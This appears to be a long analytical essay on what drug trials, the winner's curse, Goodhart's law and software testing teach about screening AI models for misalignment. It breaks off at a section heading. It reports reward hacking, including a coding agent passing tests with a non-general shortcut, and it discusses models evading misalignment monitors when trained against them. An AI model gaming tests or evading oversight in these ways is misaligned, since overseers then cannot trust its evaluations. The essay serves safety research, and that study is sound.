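# What Other Fields Teach AI Alignment About Selecting Against Imperfect Screens

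## What it means to select against an imperfect screen

In AI safety, misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers test their models for misalignment, and they can discard a model that fails or train it further until it passes. Either way, they end up with a model that passes. Because no such test is perfect, they still have to judge how strongly passing indicates that the model is aligned.

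Several fields have worked with imperfect tests for much longer than AI alignment has. Drug companies choose compounds based on noisy trial results. Software firms release whatever passes their tests. Doctors and farmers kill most of a population of germs or pests and then have to deal with the survivors. Education authorities judge schools by exam scores, and the schools know this in advance. What got through often differed from what people wanted, for reasons that varied by field. Some of those reasons also apply to AI models, though others may not.

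### Screens and their errors

A screen is any test or treatment that passes some candidates and stops others. A misalignment detector is a screen meant to tell misaligned AI models from aligned ones. A screen's true positive rate is the share of bad candidates it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good candidates it wrongly flags. The chance that a candidate that passed is good depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of candidates that were good before screening. A screen also relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what we really want. For an AI model's aims, the proxy might be its answers to a list of questions.

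A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps called gradient updates. Each update changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. In the first stage, the loss depends on how well the model predicts existing text. In later stages, a person, another model or an automatic check gives the model's answers a score, called the reward, and the updates make highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one as they would a finished model.

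*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a screen of this kind for emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. The researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, had GPT-4o grade the answers, and labelled the checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% were misaligned. That cut-off is between the original model's noise level, about 1.4%, and the level at which the misbehaviour becomes noticeable, about 8%. A 5% cut-off did marginally better on a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, but the researchers chose 6% because it gave a substantially lower miss rate. The error rates therefore depend partly on where the researchers chose to set the cut-off. The label "dangerous" is also a proxy, because it is based on another model's grades.

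Sometimes researchers can measure only one of the two rates. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. It gives a human-verified false positive rate for each of its detection methods, but only a lower bound on how often the models hacked. People can check which flagged cases were not hacks, but they have no list of the hacks that every method missed, so they can't calculate an exact true positive rate. We need both rates to work out how much evidence a pass provides.

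### Filtering and training against a screen

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott used a toy example to distinguish two uses of a misalignment detector. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on whether to train models on such detectors' verdicts, summarises it. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In the example, a developer has a list of training ideas, one in ten of which yields an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

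Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, runs the test at the very end, and starts again with a new idea if the model fails. This is filtering: the screen sorts finished candidates and changes none of them. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass as well. Of the 18 models that pass, half are aligned. The same result comes out of Bayes' rule in its odds form:

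odds of alignment after a pass = (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes) × odds before the test = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (1 ÷ 9) = 1

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 here. It raises the odds from one to nine, a 10% chance, to one to one, a 50% chance. This improvement requires repeated training. Since 18 of every 100 models pass, the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one pass.

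Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails the test. This is training against the screen, because the test's verdicts are used to change the model until it passes. MacDermott also assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that for any misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights that passes. Gradient updates change the weights in small steps, so he expects the penalty to turn the failing model into the nearby passing one and change it no further. If all models then pass, aligned or misaligned, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

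The 50% follows from the set-up, but the 10% is only what seemed likely to MacDermott. He acknowledged that nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path that training takes through the space of possible weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier statement of the worry, from 2022, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, is less extreme. He says that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He doesn't say how large each effect is, and MacDermott's figure amounts to setting the first to zero.

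MacDermott illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize, the sentence and the street corner where he is waiting, so anyone who walks past can get a translation from ChatGPT before meeting him. Alice probably finds a French speaker, but Bob's winner could be anyone who saw the poster.

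A procedure can discard things without being filtering. In rejection sampling, a common step in preparing commercial models, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a separately trained reward model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the good ones. Because the developer discards answers and then changes the model that wrote them, this is training against a screen by the definition above, even though nobody set out to train on a misalignment test. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried rejection sampling on models with deliberately induced faults. Emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, though by only half a percentage point on average. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell in just 10% of runs and tended to grow.

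Ordinary practice with validation tests, which machine-learning engineers use to compare finished models, lies somewhere in between. Engineers look at which training ideas scored well and try similar ones next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, whereas MacDermott's developer only wants a pass. MacDermott concedes this but argues that validation still involves a lot of trial and error, and that engineers find overfitting to a validation set (doing well on it for reasons that do not carry over) a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data. That experience comes mostly from systems like image classifiers, so some caution seems warranted in applying it to models that may be able to tell when someone is testing them.

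### A harder case and two replies

MacDermott's numbers are favorable to the developer. He also gives a worse case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. That roughly doubles the chance, but no one would deploy a model with a 2% chance of being aligned. Further tests could help if their errors were independent, since the likelihood ratios would then multiply. But it would take seven such tests in total to get past even odds, and seven tests of the same hidden property are unlikely to have independent errors.

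One reply to the example was that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from the same community of researchers and run on similar data and architectures. Alignment may be fairly easy, in which case many ideas work, or very hard, in which case almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. With the same test as before, a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence that the ideas are bad. Each further failure before a pass lowers it more. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always get a pass eventually, whether or not the ideas work, so the model they accept is aligned 10% of the time overall, the same figure MacDermott expected from training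 against the test.

MacDermott answered that the comparison matters when some ideas work and others do not, and that testing would still help if alignment were easy. Both points seem right, but the advantage of filtering comes from differences among the candidates, and five runs of nearly the same recipe are closer to one candidate than to five.

The other reply accepted the arithmetic but disputed the advice. Training losses already contain many proxies for alignment, since few things that developers reward have exactly zero correlation with it. A developer should compare the final odds under each way of training, which are a product of the base rate and the likelihood ratio. Training on a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base rate. In an invented example, training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but makes the test worthless.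 The developer finishes at 60%, which is better than with filtering. The reverse can also happen. Rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes may favour one that never admits anything over a mostly aligned one that admits small faults.

Current practice gives this reply some weight. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the main methods for making language models behave already train on a proxy, which is whether an answer looks good to a human or AI judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers set the reward, and in Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. The essay regards the results so far as fairly good, and it cites experiments in which training against a lie detector produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others. It also accepts MacDermott's central point that a proxy is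 a far more informative test if nobody has trained on it. It therefore favors training on some proxies and keeping others back for evaluation. If those catch misalignment before release, the developer can use what the evaluation showed about the cause and try again. A strictly held-out test allows less than that, since its results never influence training or the choice of training methods. In both cases, the proxies kept back are much less useful if they fail in the same places as the ones used in training, because they will miss the same problems.

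So the dispute is about how often training against a given screen produces the wanted property and how often it produces evasion, which means passing the screen while keeping what the screen was meant to stop. Nobody has measured either rate well.

### Goodhart's law

People who argue about detectors in training usually invoke Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin restated the idea in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. The familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is a loose law, since it doesn't specify how far the measure decays or how that happens.

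In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that selecting on a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional case with picking basketball players on height alone. The proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the proxy gives less of the goal than the score suggests. In the extremal case, hard selection pushes into a range where the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial case, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, adversaries try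 to game the chosen proxy.

The size of the effect has a mathematical treatment. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy between the two, and they model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, with m rising. They then ask what happens to the average of G among those cases. If both G and ξ follow a normal distribution and G varies more than ξ, the average grows in proportion to m:

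E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the top scorers' average G is about 80% of their average score. As the threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among them falls towards zero. The group is excellent, but it becomes hard to tell from the scores who in it is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They call a Goodhart effect weak if the average of G stays below its maximum however high the threshold goes, and strong if the average sinks to its minimum.

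The strong case needs a discrepancy with a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. An extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme error than extreme merit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the average of G falls towards zero as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same basic model to show that measure and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal has.

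This applies to MacDermott's example, because keeping only the cases above a threshold is filtering. He argued that Goodhart's law does not apply to a developer who resamples until something passes, and he is right if the pass mark is fixed and its error rates are known. But if the developer keeps raising the mark, or always takes the top scorer from ever larger batches, the error rates measured at the old mark no longer hold. The result could then be bad or just less good than it looks, depending on the tail of the error distribution, and nobody knows that tail for misalignment detectors.

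### Four ways a screen can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant list the ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break. To compare fields, it is more useful to ask what gets through the screen and whether the candidates change in response to it.

| Mechanism | Main field | What gets through | Do candidates change in response to the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error rewarded | Drug development | Candidates whose measurements happened to err upwards | No |
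| Blind spots left over | Software testing | Faults of kinds that the tests do not reach | Not by themselves; programmers repair the faults that tests reveal |
| Evasion inherited | Control of bacteria, insects and pathogens | Variants that survive or escape detection, and their descendants | Individuals need not; the population does, over generations |
| Measured people responding | School accountability | Scores that people raised because they knew the measure | Yes, often deliberately |

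The first mechanism is regressional Goodhart, and economists and statisticians call its result the winner's curse. The last is close to adversarial Goodhart. Filtering finished models mainly involves the first two, since a finished model does not change its weights in response to an upcoming test. *EvilGenie* reports a small example of a blind spot. Three times, Claude Code running Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that was not a general solution but passed both the visible and the held-out tests, because the test cases for that problem were poorly distributed.

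Training against a screen fits these mechanisms less neatly. Training changes the candidate, so the first two mechanisms can't fully explain it, but a gradient update also differs from bacteria evolving over generations and from a teacher preparing for an exam. A developer who only filters may also drift towards the third mechanism by copying the recipes of models that passed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the fourth, adversarial behaviour, out of its results because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its findings might no longer hold once stronger models were capable of it.

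### How to judge the comparisons

An argument from one field to another is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have worked out some standards for these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form. A source domain resembles a target domain in known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but undecided for the target, including the further feature in the conclusion. John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on them in 1966.

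Counting the similarities between two cases does not settle whether a feature of one carries over to the other. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, yet we can't infer anything about lines from the fact that swans of one colour flock together. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature one wants to carry over, and that the two cases have no known difference in anything essential to that connection. Her example of a failed analogy is the theory of heat as a flowing fluid, which lost support once physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

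Paul Bartha's 2010 version is more usable. It requires a clear account of why the feature follows in the source, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. The connection may be causal, or it may be a mathematical proof, and the four mechanisms rest on different kinds. The reward for chance error is a statistical result that holds for anything people measure with error and then rank, so it carries over from molecules to language models even if the two are otherwise unlike. Resistance in bacteria depends on variation, survival and inheritance. Repeated screening belongs to the positive analogy with model training, and reproduction belongs to the negative analogy, since a model in training has no offspring. Whether evasion builds up in the model anyway belongs to the neutral analogy, and depends on whether something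 in gradient training plays the role that inheritance plays in bacteria.

Even a comparison that meets Bartha's conditions supports only a modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable formal rule for how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion, and many good analogies have shown only that a hypothesis was worth testing.

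## Drug development and the winner's curse

Testing a molecule does not change it or how it affects patients. If a chosen drug does worse than its test results suggested, the cause is therefore the tests or the way people chose among the results. The same is true of AI models that a developer has finished training and only wants to rank.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, petroleum engineers at the oil company Arco, first described the winner's curse in a 1971 paper on sealed-bid auctions for drilling leases. They reported that the industry had earned less from the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 than it would have from a local credit union. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* traces their work to a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and then had budget trouble for a couple of years.

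Their explanation was that each company estimates how much oil lies under a tract, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so a company whose estimates are unbiased can still overpay for the tracts it wins. Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating this by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will probably be above it.

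A bidder who understands this can bid less than their estimate. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that economists have often argued about whether the curse exists in practice. That argument is about how bidders behave. The statistical point about the highest estimate holds regardless, even without rival bidders.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that one person comparing several options has the same problem. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will find that, on average, it turns out worse than its estimate.

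*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Option A is the one with the highest estimate, and option B is the one that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. So the gap, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large for A as for B. B's gap averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so A's gap averages zero or more.

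If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler originally reported an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations, but in 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54.

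The winner's curse is also smaller when the options share errors. If a company uses the same mistaken oil price to value every oil field, all the valuations are wrong in the same direction, so the mistake has little effect on which field ranks highest. The chosen field's valuation is still wrong, but selection did not cause that error.

### How much to discount the winner

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before anyone measures them. Suppose that the true effects of a group of drugs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that each measurement adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². The best guess at a drug's true effect is then:

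expected true effect = μ + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (measured effect − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the share of variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between drugs. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each measurement towards the mean.

Suppose a company tests ten drugs, and the true effects and measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The measured effects then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured effect averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. True effects account for half the variance in measured effects, so the true effect of that drug averages half of 2.18, or 1.09.

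Choosing this way is still worthwhile. The winner's true effect averages 1.09, compared with 0 for a drug picked at random and 1.54 for one picked by a perfect test. But if the company runs a second trial of the winner alone, the new result will also average 1.09, because the error in the second trial played no part in the choice. The drug will seem to have lost half its effect. With 100 drugs instead of ten, the best measured effect rises to about 3.55 and its true value to about 1.77, so the company gets a better drug but should also expect a larger drop in the second trial.

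If measurements are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise, it can change which drug ranks first. Suppose one drug measures 3 in a small trial with an error variance of 3, and another measures 2 in a larger trial with an error variance of 1. With the same prior as before, the first estimate shrinks to 0.75 and the second to 1, so the company should prefer the second drug.

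Ben-Haim confirms that the expected disappointment disappears if people choose by the shrunken values, but asks where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the candidates. If the measured effects have a variance of 2 and the known error variance is 1, the true effects must have a variance of about 1. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both use, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post. Estimating the prior this way requires a reasonable number of comparable candidates, and the constant fraction in the formula depends on the distributions being normal. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme measurement may need a much larger discount.

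### Promising drugs in larger trials

Drug companies usually test a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for serious toxicity, typically in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials typically have 300 to 3,000 patients, run for longer and usually measure how patients feel, function or survive. Since companies continue with the drugs that did well in phase 2, we should expect those drugs to do less well in phase 3 on average, even if every phase 2 trial was run honestly and competently.

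The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. Its *Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and medical devices with promising phase 2 results that phase 3 trials did not confirm. The problem was effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven.

Two of the cases look much as the winner's curse would predict. Iniparib was a drug for an aggressive form of breast cancer. In a phase 2 trial with 123 patients, adding it to chemotherapy significantly improved survival. In phase 3, with 519 patients, median survival was 11.8 months with iniparib and 11.1 months without it, a difference too small to show that the drug improved survival.

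The other is lithium, which researchers tried as a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They gave 44 patients either the standard drug alone or the standard drug with lithium. After 15 months, everyone taking lithium was alive, while 30% of the others had died. A later trial followed more than 200 patients for 18 months, and 50% of the lithium group survived, compared with 59% of the placebo group.

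In both cases the small and large trials measured survival, so a change of measure can't explain the difference. Chance is a plausible explanation, but the FDA did not try to establish why each product failed. Some of the other cases clearly involve something other than chance. Pfizer retracted its phase 2 article on the lung cancer drug figitumumab after finding that tumour shrinkage had not been confirmed in all the patients counted as responders.

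We also can't use the collection to estimate how often promising drugs fail, because the FDA chose the 22 cases from a larger pool to illustrate the value of phase 3 trials, and many failed trials never become public. The collection does report that roughly nine in ten drugs tested in people are never submitted for approval. That figure includes drugs that failed in early testing, so it isn't an estimate of the winner's curse either.

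### Trials that stop while they are ahead

Selection can also happen within a single trial. Researchers often look at the data before a trial is due to end, and they may stop early if the drug already seems clearly better. Random error moves the estimated effect up and down as results come in, and researchers are more likely to stop when the error favours the drug.

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared trials that stopped early for benefit with other trials of the same questions that did not. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the other trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials of a drug showed a 10% reduction in risk, this ratio would give a reduction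 of about 36% in the stopped ones. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, as one would expect if chance were responsible. It appeared whether or not the researchers had a formal statistical rule for stopping.

Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping does not bias estimates substantially. Two of them worked for a company that designs trials with flexible stopping points, but there is a good statistical reason to be careful with the 0.71. If many teams run the same trial with the same stopping rule, the trials with lucky errors will tend to stop early and the unlucky ones will run to the end. Comparing the two groups then exaggerates how far the stopped trials are from the truth, and the average over all the trials may be nearly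 right. Someone who reads only about the stopped trials will still get an inflated estimate of the effect.

### Tests that are wrong in the same way every time

A larger trial reduces the winner's curse, which arises from chance, but it does not help if researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Medical researchers call their proxies surrogate endpoints. A cholesterol level, for example, may stand in for the risk of a heart attack.

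The best-known failure of a surrogate came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Patients who have extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and monitored the heartbeat. By March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

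Every drug had already passed a test in the patients who went on to take it. But the researchers had to stop giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

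Measuring the heartbeats more carefully would not have revealed any of this. The drugs really did suppress them.

This suggests a rough way to separate the two problems. If chance inflated a result, the measured effect should shrink when measured again. If the surrogate is at fault, the measured effect should recur without the expected benefit to patients. Several of the FDA's cases fit the second pattern. The liver cancer drug brivanib acted against tumours in phase 3 as it had in phase 2, but patients did not live longer. Torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer reportedly spent over $800 million, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in both phases. In the phase 3 trial, which had more than 15,000 patients, those taking it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. Semagacestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, lowered blood levels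 of the protein that many researchers blame for the disease, but patients taking it declined faster than those on placebo.

A third problem comes up much earlier, when chemists search for molecules that act on a particular protein. They may run hundreds of thousands of compounds through an assay, a laboratory test that produces a signal, such as a glow, when a compound has the desired effect. Some compounds produce the signal without usefully acting on the protein. They may glow themselves, react with almost any protein, or clump together and interfere with the chemistry. In 2010, Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway called them pan-assay interference compounds, because they produce signals in many unrelated assays.

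Compounds that interfere with the assay matter because real hits are rare. In an invented example, a library of 100,000 compounds has ten that act on the protein and 500 that interfere with the assay. If all 510 give a signal, about 98% of the hits are false. Running the same assay again produces the same 510 hits. Chemists therefore use a counter-screen, a second test that detects the effect in a different way. If it removes 95% of the interfering compounds and keeps the real ones, ten of the remaining 35 hits are real.

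### A better screen or a bigger search

When a search fails to produce good drugs, a company can test more compounds or look for a better test. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled this choice mathematically to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools became far more powerful. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as in the early 1980s, and the cost of testing a compound against a protein fell about tenfold.

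The main quantity in their model is predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between candidates' ranking on a test and their ranking on the real outcome if the samples were very large. They distinguish it from reliability, which is how consistent repeated measurements are. Larger samples improve reliability but not predictive validity, since its definition already assumes very large samples. The heartbeat measurements in CAST could have been perfectly reliable and still had poor predictive validity for survival.

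In the model, each candidate has a test score and a true quality, which are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A candidate goes forward if its score exceeds one cut-off, and is a success if its true quality exceeds another. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the candidates that go forward are successes. When successes are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. At very low correlations, testing more candidates hardly helped.

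The arithmetic of the ten drugs gives a similar result. If true quality is measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected quality of the top scorer is ρ times the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. (In the earlier example ρ was about 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.54 gives the same 1.09.) For larger searches, the top scorer's true quality works out as follows:

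| Correlation between test and outcome | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds with a screen whose correlation with true efficacy (ρ) is 0.6 will, on average, pick a better compound than one that tests 100,000 with a correlation of 0.4. The expected top score grows slowly as compounds are added, while the expected efficacy of the chosen compound rises in proportion to ρ.

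Adding more screens of the same quality is a poor substitute for using a better one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case where one candidate in ten is good and each screen passes the top tenth. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome needed 14 candidates for each good one it found. Three screens in a row, with correlations of 0.6 with the outcome and with each other, needed 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they passed were good. An extra screen can even make the final selection worse if it correlates strongly with the first screen and weakly with the outcome.

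It is less certain how far this explains the history of drug research. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that tests with high predictive validity led to good treatments, so companies had less reason to keep working on those diseases, and the diseases that remain are the ones with poor tests. Their model does not establish this, since most of the correlations it depends on are never measured during drug development. The sensitivity to ρ is a firmer result. They repeated the analysis with other distributions and often got similar answers, though not always.

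### Choosing among AI models

A developer who tests many checkpoints or training recipes and keeps the one with the best score is in the same position as the drug company with ten candidates. On average, the chosen model's score will be better than its true performance. This happens even if the model deceives no one and doesn't know about the test.

The effect can be large with tests of a realistic size. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that each give misaligned answers exactly 6% of the time, which is the cut-off in *Trait-space Monitoring*. The developer asks each checkpoint that study's 72 questions once. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 2%, close to the model's 1.4% before finetuning. That checkpoint would seem unusually safe, although all ten have the same true rate of misaligned answers.

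Real checkpoints from one training run answer the same questions and have similar weights, so their errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the inflation, as it does for oil fields that share a price forecast. Separate training recipes may have more independent errors, and a developer who compares dozens of them has more chances to find one that scores well by luck. Stopping a training run at the checkpoint where a safety score peaks resembles stopping a drug trial at a favourable moment. In each case, testing the chosen model again on new questions would give a fairer estimate, provided that the error came from the particular questions or from randomness in the answers.

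Misalignment detectors may also have errors that stay with the model. If a model has learned to refuse open-ended questions, it will give few misaligned answers whatever its aims are, and it will do so every time. This is closer to an interfering compound than to a lucky drug trial. A model's score can then be written as:

score = true alignment + fixed error for this model + chance error

Averaging over many tests removes the third term, the chance error, but leaves the second, the fixed error. Suppose there are ten models, the true values and the fixed errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer has run enough tests to eliminate chance error. The best score again averages 2.18, and the true value behind it averages 1.09. But a second run of the test gives the same score, whereas a second trial of the drug gave 1.09. The developer could easily take the repeated score as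 confirmation.

Shrinkage would still give the right discount if the developer knew how large the fixed errors tend to be. Repeated runs of one detector cannot reveal this, because they only show how much the chance error varies. To estimate the fixed errors, the developer needs an independent way to find out which models are really misaligned.

Drug developers can check a screen against an outcome measured independently of it. The CAST researchers could count deaths, and the count did not depend on any theory about heartbeats. Some AI misbehaviour can also be checked directly. If a model has special-cased a coding test instead of solving the problem, a programmer can usually see it in the code. But there may be no such check for a hidden aim that the model has not yet acted on, and a developer may end up checking one detector against another. Scannell and Bosley warn drug researchers about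 this, since two tests can agree with each other while neither predicts the outcome in patients.

Researchers can partly test a misalignment detector by training models to be misaligned on purpose and seeing which ones it catches. This measures the detector's true positive rate on the faults they planted. Its predictive validity also depends on whether it would do as well on misalignment that arose by accident, and there is no large trial in which to measure that.

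## Software testing and the faults that tests leave behind

When a program fails a test, programmers find the fault, change the code and run the tests again, often many times before release. The finished program has passed every test partly because people kept changing it until it did. This process is closer to how developers train AI models than anything in drug development, where chemists can't repair a molecule that fails a trial. Computer scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how much people can conclude from a passed test.

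### What a passed test shows

In 1972, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A passed test proves only that the program gave the right answer for that input.

The remark is not strictly true, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra discussed exceptions in the same essay. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by trying them all, but there may be too many to try. A function that takes one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer running a billion tests per second could test in under five seconds. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to test them.

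Engineers in other fields can often infer how something will behave under conditions they haven't tested. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will presumably hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this reasoning fails for software. A small change in the input can produce a completely different output, and failures come from particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, rather than from an identifiable stress becoming too great.

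Testing can still provide statistical evidence. Suppose that a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and that testers draw n inputs independently from that same use. The chance that the program passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

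The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, since a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

This is a weak guarantee for anything that many people use. If an AI model gets through 10,000 test conversations without misbehaving, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that held a million conversations a day would misbehave in 300 of them. On a 72-question test like the one in *Trait-space Monitoring*, a checkpoint that gave no misaligned answers would support a bound of only about 4%.

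The bound also applies only to the kind of use the testers drew their inputs from. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They add that nobody knew how to use a reliability estimate from one environment to predict reliability in another.

### One failure in a billion hours

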